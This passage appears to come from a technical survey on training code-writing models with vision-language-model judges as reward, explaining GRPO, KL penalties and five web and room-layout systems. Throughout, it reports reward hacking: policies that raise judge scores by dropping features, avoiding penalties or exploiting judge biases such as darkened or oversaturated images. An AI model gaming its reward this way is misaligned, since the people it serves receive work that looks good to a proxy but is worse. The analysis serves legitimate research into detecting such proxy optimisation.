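# Vision-language models as reward models for aesthetic and functional judgements, and the risk of optimising a proxy

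## How a judged picture becomes a training signal

Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and answer in text. Developers use them to describe photographs, read documents and, increasingly, grade other models' work. In the training method described here, one model writes code for a web page, drawing, slide or room layout, ordinary software renders the code as a picture, and a VLM scores the picture. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that its later outputs score higher. Using the VLM's score in place of a human opinion makes the method affordable, but training can raise the score without improving the outputs.

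### From a request to an update

Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebGen-R1*, trained a language model of 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, to write websites of several pages. In each round, the model receives a written request, say for an online shop, and fills in the variable parts of a ready-made template. A script then checks that the required files are there. If they are, the software builds the site, serves it locally and takes screenshots in a headless browser (one that runs without a display). GPT-4o, a VLM from OpenAI, uses the screenshots and the request to give the site a single score from 0 to 5 for layout, colour, typography, fit with the requested style and any visible working parts. The site earns another 0.1 if the browser logs no errors and 0.1 if the model set out its reasoning in the required format, so the VLM's score accounts for 5 of the 5.2 available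 points. The file check and the build are gates, meaning pass-or-fail checks, and a site that fails either one gets 0 without being sent to the VLM.

The model being trained is called the policy. It writes a site one token (a short piece of text) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce many different sites. Jiang and colleagues had it write 16 sites per request. Each complete site is called a rollout, the browser's picture of it is the rendered output, and its score is the reward. The algorithm compares the 16 rewards and adjusts the policy's probabilities to make sites like those with higher rewards more likely.

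Reinforcement learning suits this job because it needs only the final number. Most neural network training sends an error signal backwards through the whole computation to work out how to adjust each parameter. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, explain that this fails for a model that writes drawings as code because the signal cannot pass through the random choice of a token. Using a reward avoids this problem, and anything that turns a picture into a number can supply one.

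### GRPO and the KL penalty

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and measures each rollout against the others for the same prompt. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

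Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a judge scores four pages 6, 7, 7 and 8. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update makes the tokens of the page that scored 8 more probable and those of the page that scored 6 less probable. The two average pages exert no pull either way.

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the page that scored 8 has a good header and a broken menu, the update reinforces both, and training separates the useful parts from the rest only over many groups. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to speed this up in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*. They record which functions in a page's code ran when a click or key press succeeded, and shift credit towards the tokens of those functions.

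Only score differences within a group affect the advantages. A judge that gives every page two points too many does no harm, since 8, 9, 9 and 10 yield the same advantages as 6, 7, 7 and 8. But 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 also yield those advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation gives a gap of a tenth of a point, which may be only noise in the judge, the same weight as a gap of a full point. If all four pages score 7, the policy learns nothing from the group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes omitting the division on the ground that it biases the optimisation, and Rodriguez and colleagues likewise subtract only the mean. Scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8 then yield advantages of −1, 0, 0 and 1, while 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 yield −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1.

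Two mechanisms keep the policy from changing too much. The first, clipping, works within a single update. For each token, GRPO divides the probability under the updated policy by the probability under the policy that generated the rollout, which gives a ratio ρ. Jiang and colleagues set the clipping width ε to 0.2, so once a token from a good page has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further adds nothing to the objective.

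Over hundreds of updates the policy can still drift a long way, and the KL penalty puts a price on that drift. It compares the policy with a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and a weight β sets the cost. For each token, GRPO maximises

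min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL

averaged over all tokens and rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the KL term as q/p − log(q/p) − 1, where p is the token's probability under the policy and q its probability under the reference model. The estimate is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. A token whose probability has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 costs 0.5 + 0.69 − 1, or about 0.19. With the β of 0.01 that Jiang and colleagues used, the charge shrinks to 0.002, a light weight beside an advantage of 1.41.

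Jiang and colleagues include the penalty to preserve the quality of the generated code as text. The penalty does not measure whether a page is good, and it penalises improvements as well as tricks that exploit the reward.

### Why looks need a judge

In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one, and in much of programming it can run unit tests. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes rewards from such checks as verifiable because a fixed procedure computes them, with no human labels and no learned model of taste. The attractiveness of a page can't be checked against a known answer. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the quality of a generated image depends jointly on its appeal, realism and fit with the prompt, and that the available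 rewards are imperfect stand-ins for human judgement of these.

Automated tests can measure only part of a page's usability. *WebVibe* (2026) computes the share of navigation and widget tests that a page passes in a browser, which is as easy to check as a unit test. But each request needs its own tests, and a menu can pass them all even if visitors can't find it. Jiang and colleagues considered having a software agent click through every site during training, but rejected the idea as too slow, too expensive and too noisy. They also acknowledged that a page can look flawless in a screenshot even if some of its buttons do nothing. Later in 2026, Wang and colleagues did use such an agent in training, for browser games, and had a VLM grade what happened after each action.

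Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called having people rate every rollout "prohibitively expensive", and it still is. Their contractors needed three to five seconds to compare two video clips, each one or two seconds long. Rodriguez and colleagues produced 2,048 drawings per training step for 500 steps, or just over a million in about three days. At three to five seconds per drawing, rating each one once would take between 850 and 1,400 hours, and a website takes longer to judge than a short clip. The raters would also have to finish each batch within minutes to keep the hardware from standing idle.

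One person's opinion is also weak evidence. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected between 9 and 19 votes per pair for the image comparisons they commissioned. To avoid having people judge everything the policy did, Christiano and colleagues asked them about less than 1% of it, trained a model to predict their answers, and used its predictions as the reward.

### Three kinds of visual reward

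If a target picture exists, the reward can be similarity to it. *IR4RL* (2026) trains a model to write a program that redraws a given image, and rewards it for how closely the rendering resembles the original. The program may differ completely from one a human would write, as long as it draws the right thing. Rodriguez and colleagues measure similarity in several ways. One reward puts both images on a common brightness scale, averages the squared differences between their pixels and subtracts the result from 1. Another uses DreamSim, a model that compares images by their content, so that a slightly shifted shape does not count as a gross error. Such rewards measure how well the model copies a target, so they can't be used for a request like "a cheerful home page for a bakery", which doesn't come with one.

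Preference scorers need no target. They are models that learn from human choices to give an image a number. PickScore, which Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built, is a standard example. Users of a web app wrote a prompt, received two generated images and picked the one they liked better or declared a tie. The scorer starts from CLIP, a pair of encoders that turn a text and an image into lists of numbers (vectors) of equal length. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and scales the sum:

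s(prompt, image) = E_text(prompt) · E_image(image) · T

Training on about 584,000 of these examples adjusted the encoders until the difference between two scores predicted which image a user would choose. The predicted probability that the user chooses the first image is 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)), so an image that scores one point higher has a predicted 73% chance of being chosen. The scores have no natural zero, and they reflect the taste of the people who voted on the images of that time. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose more pleasing pictures than plain CLIP did, though these sometimes followed the prompt less closely.

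Newer scorers are built on VLMs instead of CLIP. Ma and colleagues added a small network to Qwen2-VL that outputs a score and an estimate of its uncertainty. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a scorer built on a 27-billion-parameter VLM and trained on around 5 million votes. These scorers still output numbers learned from votes rather than answers in words. *Z-Reward* (2026) warns that a single number can lose too much of a subjective judgement. Its method further blurs the distinction between scorers and VLMs that answer in words, because a VLM first reasons about a written rubric and a faster model is then trained to reproduce the resulting scores.

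A VLM judge works from written instructions. The developer describes what a good page looks like, attaches screenshots and asks for a score, a choice between two pages or a completed checklist. *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave its judge the user's prompt, the code and three screenshots, taken after the page loaded and then one and two seconds later, so that movement would show. The reward was the judge's score, reduced for overlong answers and set to zero if any screenshot was invalid. The VLM's score was the only measure of quality in the reward.

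A VLM judge is easier to adapt than a preference scorer. Moving it from web pages to slides takes new instructions, whereas a preference scorer would need new votes. The drawback is that the judge's standard may not reflect any human choices about slides, because it comes from the instructions and whatever preferences the VLM learned in training.

Designers also combine different kinds of reward. *WebVibe* bases half the reward on passing functional tests and half on a VLM's estimate of how closely the page resembles reference screenshots. It then multiplies the total by a gate that is zero if the page does not render.

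### Proxy and objective

Each of these numbers is a proxy reward, a measurable score that training maximises in place of what people want. Here the true objective, or true reward, is the considered preference of the page's intended users. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a proxy is a score that correlates with the true reward on the outputs of some starting policy, and optimising the proxy can break that correlation. A judge that ranks a model's current pages well may therefore rank its pages badly after further training of the model.

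Reward hacking means increasing the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Wang and colleagues report a clear case from their browser games, where the policy raised its interaction scores by simplifying the visuals and leaving out features, and the judge failed to detect the loss.

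Over-optimisation is training past the point where a rising proxy reward still improves the true objective. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition that requires the true reward to fall as the proxy rises, so a plateau would not count. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models, using a large reward model in place of human raters to supply the true score. That score rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

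A KL penalty is a common precaution against this, but Gao and colleagues found that it did not change the true score at any given distance from the initial policy. Its effect was therefore like stopping training early. They cautioned that the finding might depend on their settings. If it also holds for visual judges, a KL penalty can keep a policy from moving far past the point where the true score peaks, but cannot raise the peak score.

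## Systems trained on a vision-language model's verdict

### From similarity to verdicts

Engineers who train simulated robots usually write the reward by hand. For standing up, it can be the height of the robot's body. Many other tasks have no such formula. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the formula with a sentence. They trained a simulated humanoid to hold poses, using CLIP to compare a picture of the body with a description such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward was the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vectors for the two, which is 1 when they point the same way:

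R(image) = (E_text · E_image) / (‖E_text‖ ‖E_image‖)

"Zero-shot" means nobody trained CLIP on examples of the task. CLIP outputs vectors instead of words, so it is not a VLM judge as defined here, but it was the only source of the reward.

A human rater watched 100 attempts at each pose and counted an attempt as a success if the body held the pose for at least half the time. The success rate was 100% for five of the eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for standing on one leg and crossing the arms. The rater also co-wrote the paper, which weakens the evidence a little. For each pose the team tested the policy version with the highest CLIP reward, so for two poses the highest-reward policy failed every attempt. Kneeling, the splits, the lotus position and raised arms all required the largest public CLIP model. In a simpler task, driving a car up a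 hill, training failed until the team gave the car and the hill realistic textures.

In the same year, DDPO, a method for training image generators, took one of its rewards from a VLM. By 2025, VLMs could follow a written rubric, and developers began using VLM scores to train models that write web pages and arrange rooms.

### When a judge is the sole reward

A VLM judge is the sole reward if its score is the only measure of quality in the reward, even if the developer adds checks on validity or length. This means that among outputs that fully pass every check, the reward depends only on the judge's score and increases with it.

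A system that combines a judge with a render check meets the definition, because only the judge ranks the pages that render. Jiang and colleagues added points for passing a check, but this doesn't change how the passing pages rank, since they all get the same bonus.

Multiplying the judge's score by a length penalty is a more borderline case. ReLook, the web-page system of Li and colleagues, uses a factor that is 1 up to 12,000 tokens and falls linearly to 0 at 14,000. A 13,000-token page that the judge scores at 0.9 therefore earns 0.45, less than a shorter page that earns 0.5. The penalty can reverse the judge's ranking, but it has no effect below 12,000 tokens, so the judge still counts as the sole reward. A penalty on every token would fail that test, because it would give different rewards to equally scored pages of different lengths, making brevity a measure of quality.

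A VLM counts as the sole reward here if every judgement of quality comes from a VLM. This includes rewards that add up two VLM verdicts, for instance one on a screenshot and one on a session of clicking through the page. It excludes rewards that average a VLM's score with geometric rules, because those rules also measure quality. For example, a VLM can give two room layouts the same score even though a chair stands inside a table in one of them, and a rule that detects the overlap is detecting a fault in the room itself.

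In a mixed reward, the judge's weight may not reflect its influence. GRPO uses only score differences within a group, so a judge with a weight of 0.8 contributes nothing if it gives every rollout the same score. A judge with a weight of only 0.15 can dominate if its scores span a wider range than the other reward terms.

### ReLook

The policy in ReLook is a language model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. It writes a plan and the page's code, and a browser cut off from the network runs the code and takes three timed screenshots. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open VLM from Alibaba, gives the three screenshots a single score between 0 and 1 for fit with the request, layout, typography, colour and any interaction that the request calls for. The policy can also ask the same VLM for written feedback and revise the page, and each revision goes through the same steps. The reward for the whole rollout is

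R = (average score over the rounds) × (length factor)

or zero if the screenshots are invalid. GRPO compares eight rollouts per request. Training ran for at most 40 steps of about 80 minutes each on 64 GPUs, half of which ran the judge. The share of valid renders rose from about 40% to about 80% along the way, so part of the increase in reward came from pages that simply displayed.

Revisions sometimes scored lower than the pages they replaced. Li and colleagues first tried a negative reward for each such revision, but the policy learned to avoid the penalty by revising less often, and so missed possible improvements. They then dropped the penalty and kept a revision only if it beat the best score so far, allowing ten attempts per round.

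This rule requires no minimum margin and no second scoring, so a lucky score can be mistaken for progress. Suppose that ten attempts were all as good as the original and that their scores differed only by chance. Ties aside, there would be a 10 in 11 chance that at least one of them beat the original. Steadily rising scores within a rollout are therefore weak evidence that the page is getting better.

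Li and colleagues measured the results with Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google VLM that had no part in the reward. It graded pages for tasks from ArtifactsBench, a benchmark whose makers report over 90% agreement between such judges and human experts. On a sample of 300 tasks, the Qwen2.5-7B policy scored 21.59 out of 100 before training, 24.89 after training on the training judge's score without revisions, and 27.88 with the full method. In the full method, the training judge also gave the trained policy feedback while it wrote its test pages. Without that feedback the policy scored 25.44, so almost two fifths of the total gain depended on it.

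Unit tests measure performance without a VLM. On a set of HTML tasks, training on the judge's score without revisions lowered the Qwen model's pass rate from 65.00% to 63.25%, even though Gemini's grade rose. The full method raised the pass rate to 67.50%. A Llama model of similar size improved on these tests with both methods, so the drop may be specific to the Qwen model or may be noise.

Li and colleagues also had five people run pages from the trained Qwen model and the original model for 100 tasks, without knowing which model had made which page. By majority vote, the trained model's page was better in 50 cases, the same in 30 and worse in 20. This is direct evidence that people preferred the results of training, but it doesn't show how much of the preference came from better design, because the trained model also revised its work and produced more pages that rendered. The share of valid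 renders was low at the start of training, so some of the 50 wins may have been against a broken page.

### Judges that click

Two web systems from autumn 2025 also use a verdict from an agent, a model that operates the live page, to judge what a screenshot can't show.

*Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models named AesCoder, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, trained to write single-page sites. GPT-5 scores each page from the user's request and a full-page screenshot, awarding up to 40 points for following the request, 30 for looks and readability and 30 for structure. An agent built on GPT-4o then lists the most important elements, tries up to three of them, and compares screenshots from before and after each action to decide whether the page responded correctly. A syntax checker adds a score of 1 or −1.

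The weights are 0.8 for GPT-5's score, 0.1 for the agent's and 0.1 for the syntax check, so AesCoder has a sole reward in the sense above, and most of that reward depends on a still picture. Xiao and colleagues limited the agent to three elements because such agents often fail, and a failed click counts against the page even if the agent was at fault.

Xiao and colleagues measured the gain on OpenDesign, their own benchmark of 840 requests. Reinforcement learning started from models they had already fine-tuned on example pages. It raised the smaller model's screenshot score from 78.1 to 81.9 out of 100 and its successful interactions per page from 0.62 to 1.04. For the larger model, the screenshot score rose from 78.5 to 81.2 and the interactions from 0.70 to 0.94. OpenDesign scores pages with the same two VLM agents and the same method as the reward.

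The judge needed to see the page. In a comparison run where the judge read the code as text and the reward included no clicking, the smaller model reached only 79.0 and the larger one 78.2, about where they had started.

Some evidence suggests that OpenDesign reflects human taste. In September 2025 its ranking of ten well-known models closely matched that of Design Arena, a site where people vote on web designs, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Ten people also compared 200 pairs of pages from those models. GPT's choices matched theirs 80.9% of the time, while they agreed with one another 68.7% of the time. But these were general-purpose models, whereas AesCoder was trained to raise the scores that OpenDesign reports, which is the kind of optimisation that *Correlated Proxies* warns about.

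In a separate human test on 100 requests, people preferred AesCoder's pages to those of two open models with around 30 billion parameters more than 55% of the time, and to those of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 nearly half of the time. That is a strong result for a small model, but it can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because AesCoder had already passed the two open models' OpenDesign scores of 69.4 and 73.7 after fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning.

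*WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gave function a larger share of the reward. Its policy builds a website in up to 20 rounds of edits. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a smaller model from the same family as ReLook's judge, grades a screenshot of the landing page from 0 to 5. Once the page looks satisfactory, an agent tests the functions the user asked for, and a grade from 1 to 5 records how many worked. The reward for a round is the sum of the two grades, so looks and function carry about equal weight. Each round has its own advantage, so the update can favour a good edit in an otherwise poor rollout. Lu and colleagues left out the KL penalty so that the policy could adapt more freely to the reward.

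On WebGen-Bench, a benchmark with 647 functional test cases, reinforcement learning that rewarded both a screenshot grade and a function grade raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 38.9% to 45.4% and its appearance score from 3.4 to 3.7 out of 5. Most of the model's overall improvement came earlier, when fine-tuning on about 700 examples from a stronger model raised its scores from 12.4% and 1.6 to 38.9% and 3.4. Rewarding both grades worked much better than rewarding either alone. The screenshot grade alone gave 40.2% and 3.5, and the function grade alone gave 40.4% and 3.4.

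GPT-4o supplied the appearance scores, but the functional tests relied on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the VLM also used in the reward. Lu and colleagues had people review that VLM's grades, and the reviewers accepted 93.6% to 95.6% of the screenshot grades and 89.6% to 91.4% of the function grades. These 2025 figures probably overstate the VLM's accuracy, because the reviewers saw each grade before deciding whether it was right. The websites in the review also came from larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, rather than from the policy trained on the grades.

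### Room layouts

Software can compute whether two pieces of furniture overlap, so developers of layout systems tend to combine a judge with geometric rules. Pan and Liu (2025), in *MetaSpatial*, trained VLMs of 3 and 7 billion parameters to place a given list of objects in a room. The policy writes coordinates, the 3D program Blender draws the room, and GPT-4o grades the picture from 1 to 10 on each of five criteria: realism, function, choice and layout of furniture, colours and materials, and overall atmosphere. The reward is

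R = (sum of grades) / 50 + 0.5 · format − 0.2 · collisions − 0.2 · violations

Format runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the output is well formed. Collisions is the share of objects that overlap, and violations is the share that break limits such as the walls of the room. GPT-4o's grades can change the reward by up to 0.9, and the two geometric terms can together change it by up to 0.4, so the grades account for about 70% of the possible range among well-formed layouts. One of the five grades covers colours and materials, which the policy does not choose.

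Training raised the score GPT-4o gave the larger model from 0.35 to 0.58, out of a maximum of 1. Collisions fell from 38.2% to 13.7% and violations from 95.5% to 76.2%. GPT-4o judged the outputs in both training and evaluation, and Pan and Liu report no human test. Their overall score rose from 0.51 to 0.89, but this isn't independent evidence, because applying the reward formula to the separate results gives exactly these numbers.

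Pan and Liu also trained the model with parts of the reward removed. Without GPT-4o's grades in the reward, GPT-4o still scored the results at 0.45, so the rules alone produced more than two fifths of the gain. With the grades but without the geometric rules, the score reached only 0.40, so the rules raised GPT-4o's score more than its own grades did. The collision counts are the strongest evidence of progress because they come from geometry. The violation counts show that GPT-4o could be lenient, since it gave an average of 0.58 to layouts in which three quarters of the objects still broke a limit.

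Zhang, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *ScenePilot*, took up a related task, the repair of rooms that other programs have generated. Their policy, a VLM of 4 billion parameters, makes one change at a time. It can move, turn, resize, add or delete an object, or stop. The reward depends on how much the change improves the room, with Δ standing for the difference between after and before:

R = 0.30 · format + 0.40 · Δphysical + 0.15 · Δspatial + 0.15 · Δjudge

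The physical score reflects collisions and objects outside the room, and the spatial score reflects relations such as "next to". The judge, GPT-5.4, grades layout, plausibility and completeness from an overhead view and a diagonal view.

The judge's score has a weight of 0.15, but it runs from 0 to 10, while the physical and spatial scores run from 0 to 1. In a room of ten objects, separating two that collide raises the physical score by 0.1 and the reward by 0.04. A rise of 0.27 points in GPT-5.4's score increases the reward by the same amount. How far the judge dominates in practice depends on how much its scores vary between possible repairs. Its instructions about this are contradictory, because it is told to be generous and use the range from 7 to 10, and later to use the whole scale from 0 to 10.

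Zhang and colleagues tested the policy on SceneEval, an outside benchmark. On rooms from a generator called ReSpace, reinforcement learning raised the overall score from 57.80 to 59.79 out of 100. Collisions between objects fell from 22.0% to 18.3%, but the score for proper object support worsened from 18.8 to 10.8. No rule in the reward covers support, so only GPT-5.4's grade could have lowered the reward for leaving objects in mid-air.

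GPT-5.4 had two more roles. During the test, its grade and the physical score determined which repairs were kept. Removing this filter lowered the overall score from 59.79 to 55.75, a larger change than the two-point gain from reinforcement learning. GPT-5.4 also graded the finished rooms, and its average for ReSpace reportedly rose from 6.91 to 7.33 after repair. The size of that gain is uncertain because the paper's appendix lists the same component grades for a different repair agent, run by GPT-5.4, and gives 7.17 for ScenePilot. Gemini-3-Flash, which had no other role, gave the ReSpace rooms an average of 6.54 before repair and 7.05 after it.

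Human rankings mostly agree. Fifteen graduate students ranked rooms without knowing where they came from, and on average they placed the repaired ReSpace rooms ahead of the originals for layout, relations and completeness. For a second generator, LayoutVLM, they preferred the repaired rooms on layout and relations but saw almost no difference in completeness. This is consistent with the set-up, in which ScenePilot could move and turn objects in LayoutVLM's rooms but not add missing ones. The students compared repaired rooms with unrepaired ones, so their rankings reflect the fine-tuning and the filter as well as the reinforcement learning.

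### When the evaluator is also a VLM

Four of the five systems used a VLM from the reward again to measure at least part of the gain.

| System | VLM in the reward | Evaluators | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: ReLook | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemini-2.5-Pro; unit tests | Trained model against original |
| Xiao and colleagues: AesCoder | GPT-5 and GPT-4o | GPT-5 and GPT-4o | Trained model against other developers' models |
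| Lu and colleagues: WebGen-Agent | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B for function; GPT-4o for looks | Review of the VLM's grades |
| Pan and Liu: MetaSpatial | GPT-4o | GPT-4o; geometric rules | None |
| Zhang and colleagues: ScenePilot | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4; Gemini-3-Flash; SceneEval | Repaired rooms against unrepaired rooms |

Such results can be interpreted by treating a judge's score as q + s + e, where q is quality as people see it, s is error that VLMs have in common and e is error peculiar to this VLM. Training can raise the score through any of the three terms. If the same VLM also measures the gain, the measured gain is Δq + Δs + Δe. A habit that the judge overrates, such as putting a fashionable colour gradient on every page, then counts as an improvement in both training and evaluation. MetaSpatial's rise from 0.35 to 0.58 could be any mixture of the three. Such a rise does show that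 the optimisation worked. On a benchmark with new requests, such as OpenDesign, it also shows that what the policy learned carries over to them.

Grading with a different VLM removes most of Δe. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave ReLook higher grades, which makes it unlikely that the policy had merely learned the quirks of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the judge used in training. Δs remains because Gemini graded screenshots from the same three moments as Qwen, so both could give a high grade to a page with a button that looks convincing but does nothing.

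Measuring Δq requires people to compare a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. Of the five systems, only ReLook was tested this way, on 100 tasks and with a starting model that often failed to produce a working page. AesCoder started from a stronger, fine-tuned model, so any further gain had to come from better design. Its 3.8 points on OpenDesign would be more informative if people had also compared its final pages with that model's.

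## Scores, comparisons and checklists as forms of reward

Most of the judges described so far return a number for each output. A developer can instead ask a VLM to pick the better of two pages, rank a group of pages, or answer a list of yes/no questions. These methods can produce different rankings of the same pages, and each leaves something out.

### Five forms of verdict

For an absolute score, the judge looks at one rendered output and returns a number S on a scale from 0 to M. The reward is usually

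r = S / M

Scoring each page separately takes one call per rollout, and the average score over many requests indicates whether the policy's work is improving by the judge's standard. But the judge doesn't see the other pages, so a 7 in one call may not mean the same as a 7 in the next. Judges may also use only a small part of the scale, giving pages of different quality similar scores.

The probability of a "yes" token makes a finer scale out of a yes/no question such as "Is this page well designed?" Before a VLM writes its answer, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The reward compares two of them:

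r = p_yes / (p_yes + p_no)

Two pages that would both get a written "yes" can therefore receive scores of 0.6 and 0.9. *When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) mentions Edit-R1, an image-editing system that takes its reward from a VLM's logits, the raw values behind these probabilities. This kind of score measures how sure the judge is, rather than how good the page is. If the judge is 99% sure that a competent page deserves a yes, an outstanding page can hardly score higher.

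A win rate comes from comparing every pair of rollouts in a group of G:

wᵢ = (number of rollouts that rollout i beats) / (G − 1)

Comparing every pair of rollouts takes 28 comparisons for a group of eight and 120 for a group of 16. Each comparison has one winner, so the group's average win rate is always 0.5, even if every page is bad. This doesn't harm the GRPO update, because GRPO subtracts the group's average anyway. But the average reward curve stays at 0.5, so the developer can't use it to tell whether the pages are getting better or worse.

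For a ranking within a group, the judge sees all the rollouts at once and puts them in order. One way to turn the order into a reward is

rᵢ = (G − rankᵢ) / (G − 1)

which gives 1 to the best and 0 to the worst. If no pairwise verdicts contradict each other, win rates come out exactly the same. A ranking needs only one call but sets the judge a harder task, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Scene-Designer*, found with furnished rooms. They damaged good rooms to different degrees and tested whether a judge could recover the order, which in most cases followed from the severity of the damage. GPT-5.2 got 72% of 94 pairs right but only 15% of 55 four-room rankings, where guessing would get about 4%. A smaller model that they had trained on such comparisons managed 89% and 76%.

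The last form is the pass rate on a checklist of yes/no questions:

r = (number of questions passed) / (number of questions)

Some developers give the checklist questions different weights. Unlike a single score, a checklist shows which requirement a page failed. But anything that no question covers can get worse without lowering the reward. Once all rollouts pass every question, the policy has nothing more to learn from the checklist.

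### Small differences, large advantages

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 7.0, 7.1, 7.1 and 7.2 affect the policy as much as scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8. The harm depends on how much of the difference between scores is noise. Suppose the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If true quality within a group has a standard deviation of 1, noise accounts for 1% of the variance in the scores. If that standard deviation is only 0.05, noise accounts for 80%, yet the group affects the policy just as much.

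Random errors partly cancel out over many groups, but a consistent bias doesn't. Suppose a judge gives slightly darker images an extra 0.05 points. That bonus hardly matters when the images differ greatly in quality, but when they are nearly equal it can decide their order, and the division then magnifies it in the same direction every time.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this effect "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking in image generation. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a model that generates images directly instead of writing code, with two scorers that rate one image at a time. Under HPSv2, a preference scorer, the reward kept rising while the images became garishly saturated, and quality collapsed around step 160. Under UnifiedReward, the images grew unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores were closer together and it failed sooner, as the explanation predicts,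 but two scorers are too few to establish a pattern.

To fix this, they had UnifiedReward-Think compare each image with the seven others for the same prompt, and used the win rates in place of scores in the GRPO formula. As a control, they also converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates, with each image counted as beating every image that scored lower. The table shows two measures of how well the images followed their prompts. UniGenBench is the team's own benchmark, graded by Gemini-2.5-Pro, and GenEval is an outside one.

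| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| UnifiedReward-Think win rates | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the main stabilising factor, and report that the conversion alone removed much of the darkening. But on UniGenBench, the conversion accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points between UnifiedReward's scores and the full method. The other 5.14 points came with the switch to a model that looks at both images together, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of seeing both images together from that of using a different model.

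Win rates don't stop the amplification either, because the method still divides them by their standard deviation. Four images in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 whether the images differ a lot or hardly at all. Converting scores to win rates does reduce the influence of an image that the scorer greatly overrates, which may be why the darkening eased. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above seven equal ones has an advantage of 2.65. If the reward depends only on a strict order, the top image gets 1.53 no matter how far ahead it is.

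The method tolerated some random error. When the team reversed 10% of the verdicts at random during training, the UniGenBench result fell only to 67.92. This tested the effect of random mistakes, but not of a judge that always favours the same flaw. The extra comparisons raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of 16.

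### Absolute and relative rewards for web pages

*UI2Code^N* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward on web code. Its policy, a VLM with 9 billion parameters, sees a screenshot and writes a page that reproduces it. In a second task, called polishing, the policy revises an existing attempt to match the screenshot more closely. The judge, GLM-4.5V, therefore assesses resemblance to a picture, which is easier than judging whether an original design is good.

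At first the judge scored each attempt separately from 0 to 100. In polishing, where the attempts look much alike, these scores were inconsistent between calls. The team then showed the judge two attempts and the target in a single call so that both scores would be on the same scale. In the final version, the judge compares the 16 rollouts for each request in a tournament, and each rollout's reward depends on its wins.

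Yang and colleagues trained several copies of the same fine-tuned model with the same settings but different rewards. In polishing, absolute scores improved synthetic pages only a little and did not consistently improve real ones, while the tournament gave the best results on both. In writing pages from scratch, absolute VLM scores helped moderately, but less than the relative reward. Rewarding similarity as measured by CLIP, the older image-and-text model, left the policy worse than before reinforcement learning.

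The tournament judge also received extra training on 8,500 comparisons labelled by Gemini-2.5-Pro. This raised its agreement with people on 100 test cases from 62% to 94%, so some of the tournament's advantage may come from a better judge. The polishing results have a further weakness because Gemini-2.5-Pro both labelled the judge's training comparisons and graded the policy's outputs.

The evidence that the full training worked is better for pages written from scratch. On Design2Code, a benchmark of real web pages, four VLMs from different developers all scored the policy higher after reinforcement learning. GLM-4.5V's scores rose the least, by 6.4 points, compared with 9.1 to 9.5 for the other three. If the policy had mainly learned GLM-4.5V's quirks, that model's scores would probably have risen the most. However, GLM-4.5V also gave the highest scores before training, so its scores had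 the least room to rise.

### Comparisons with a fixed standard

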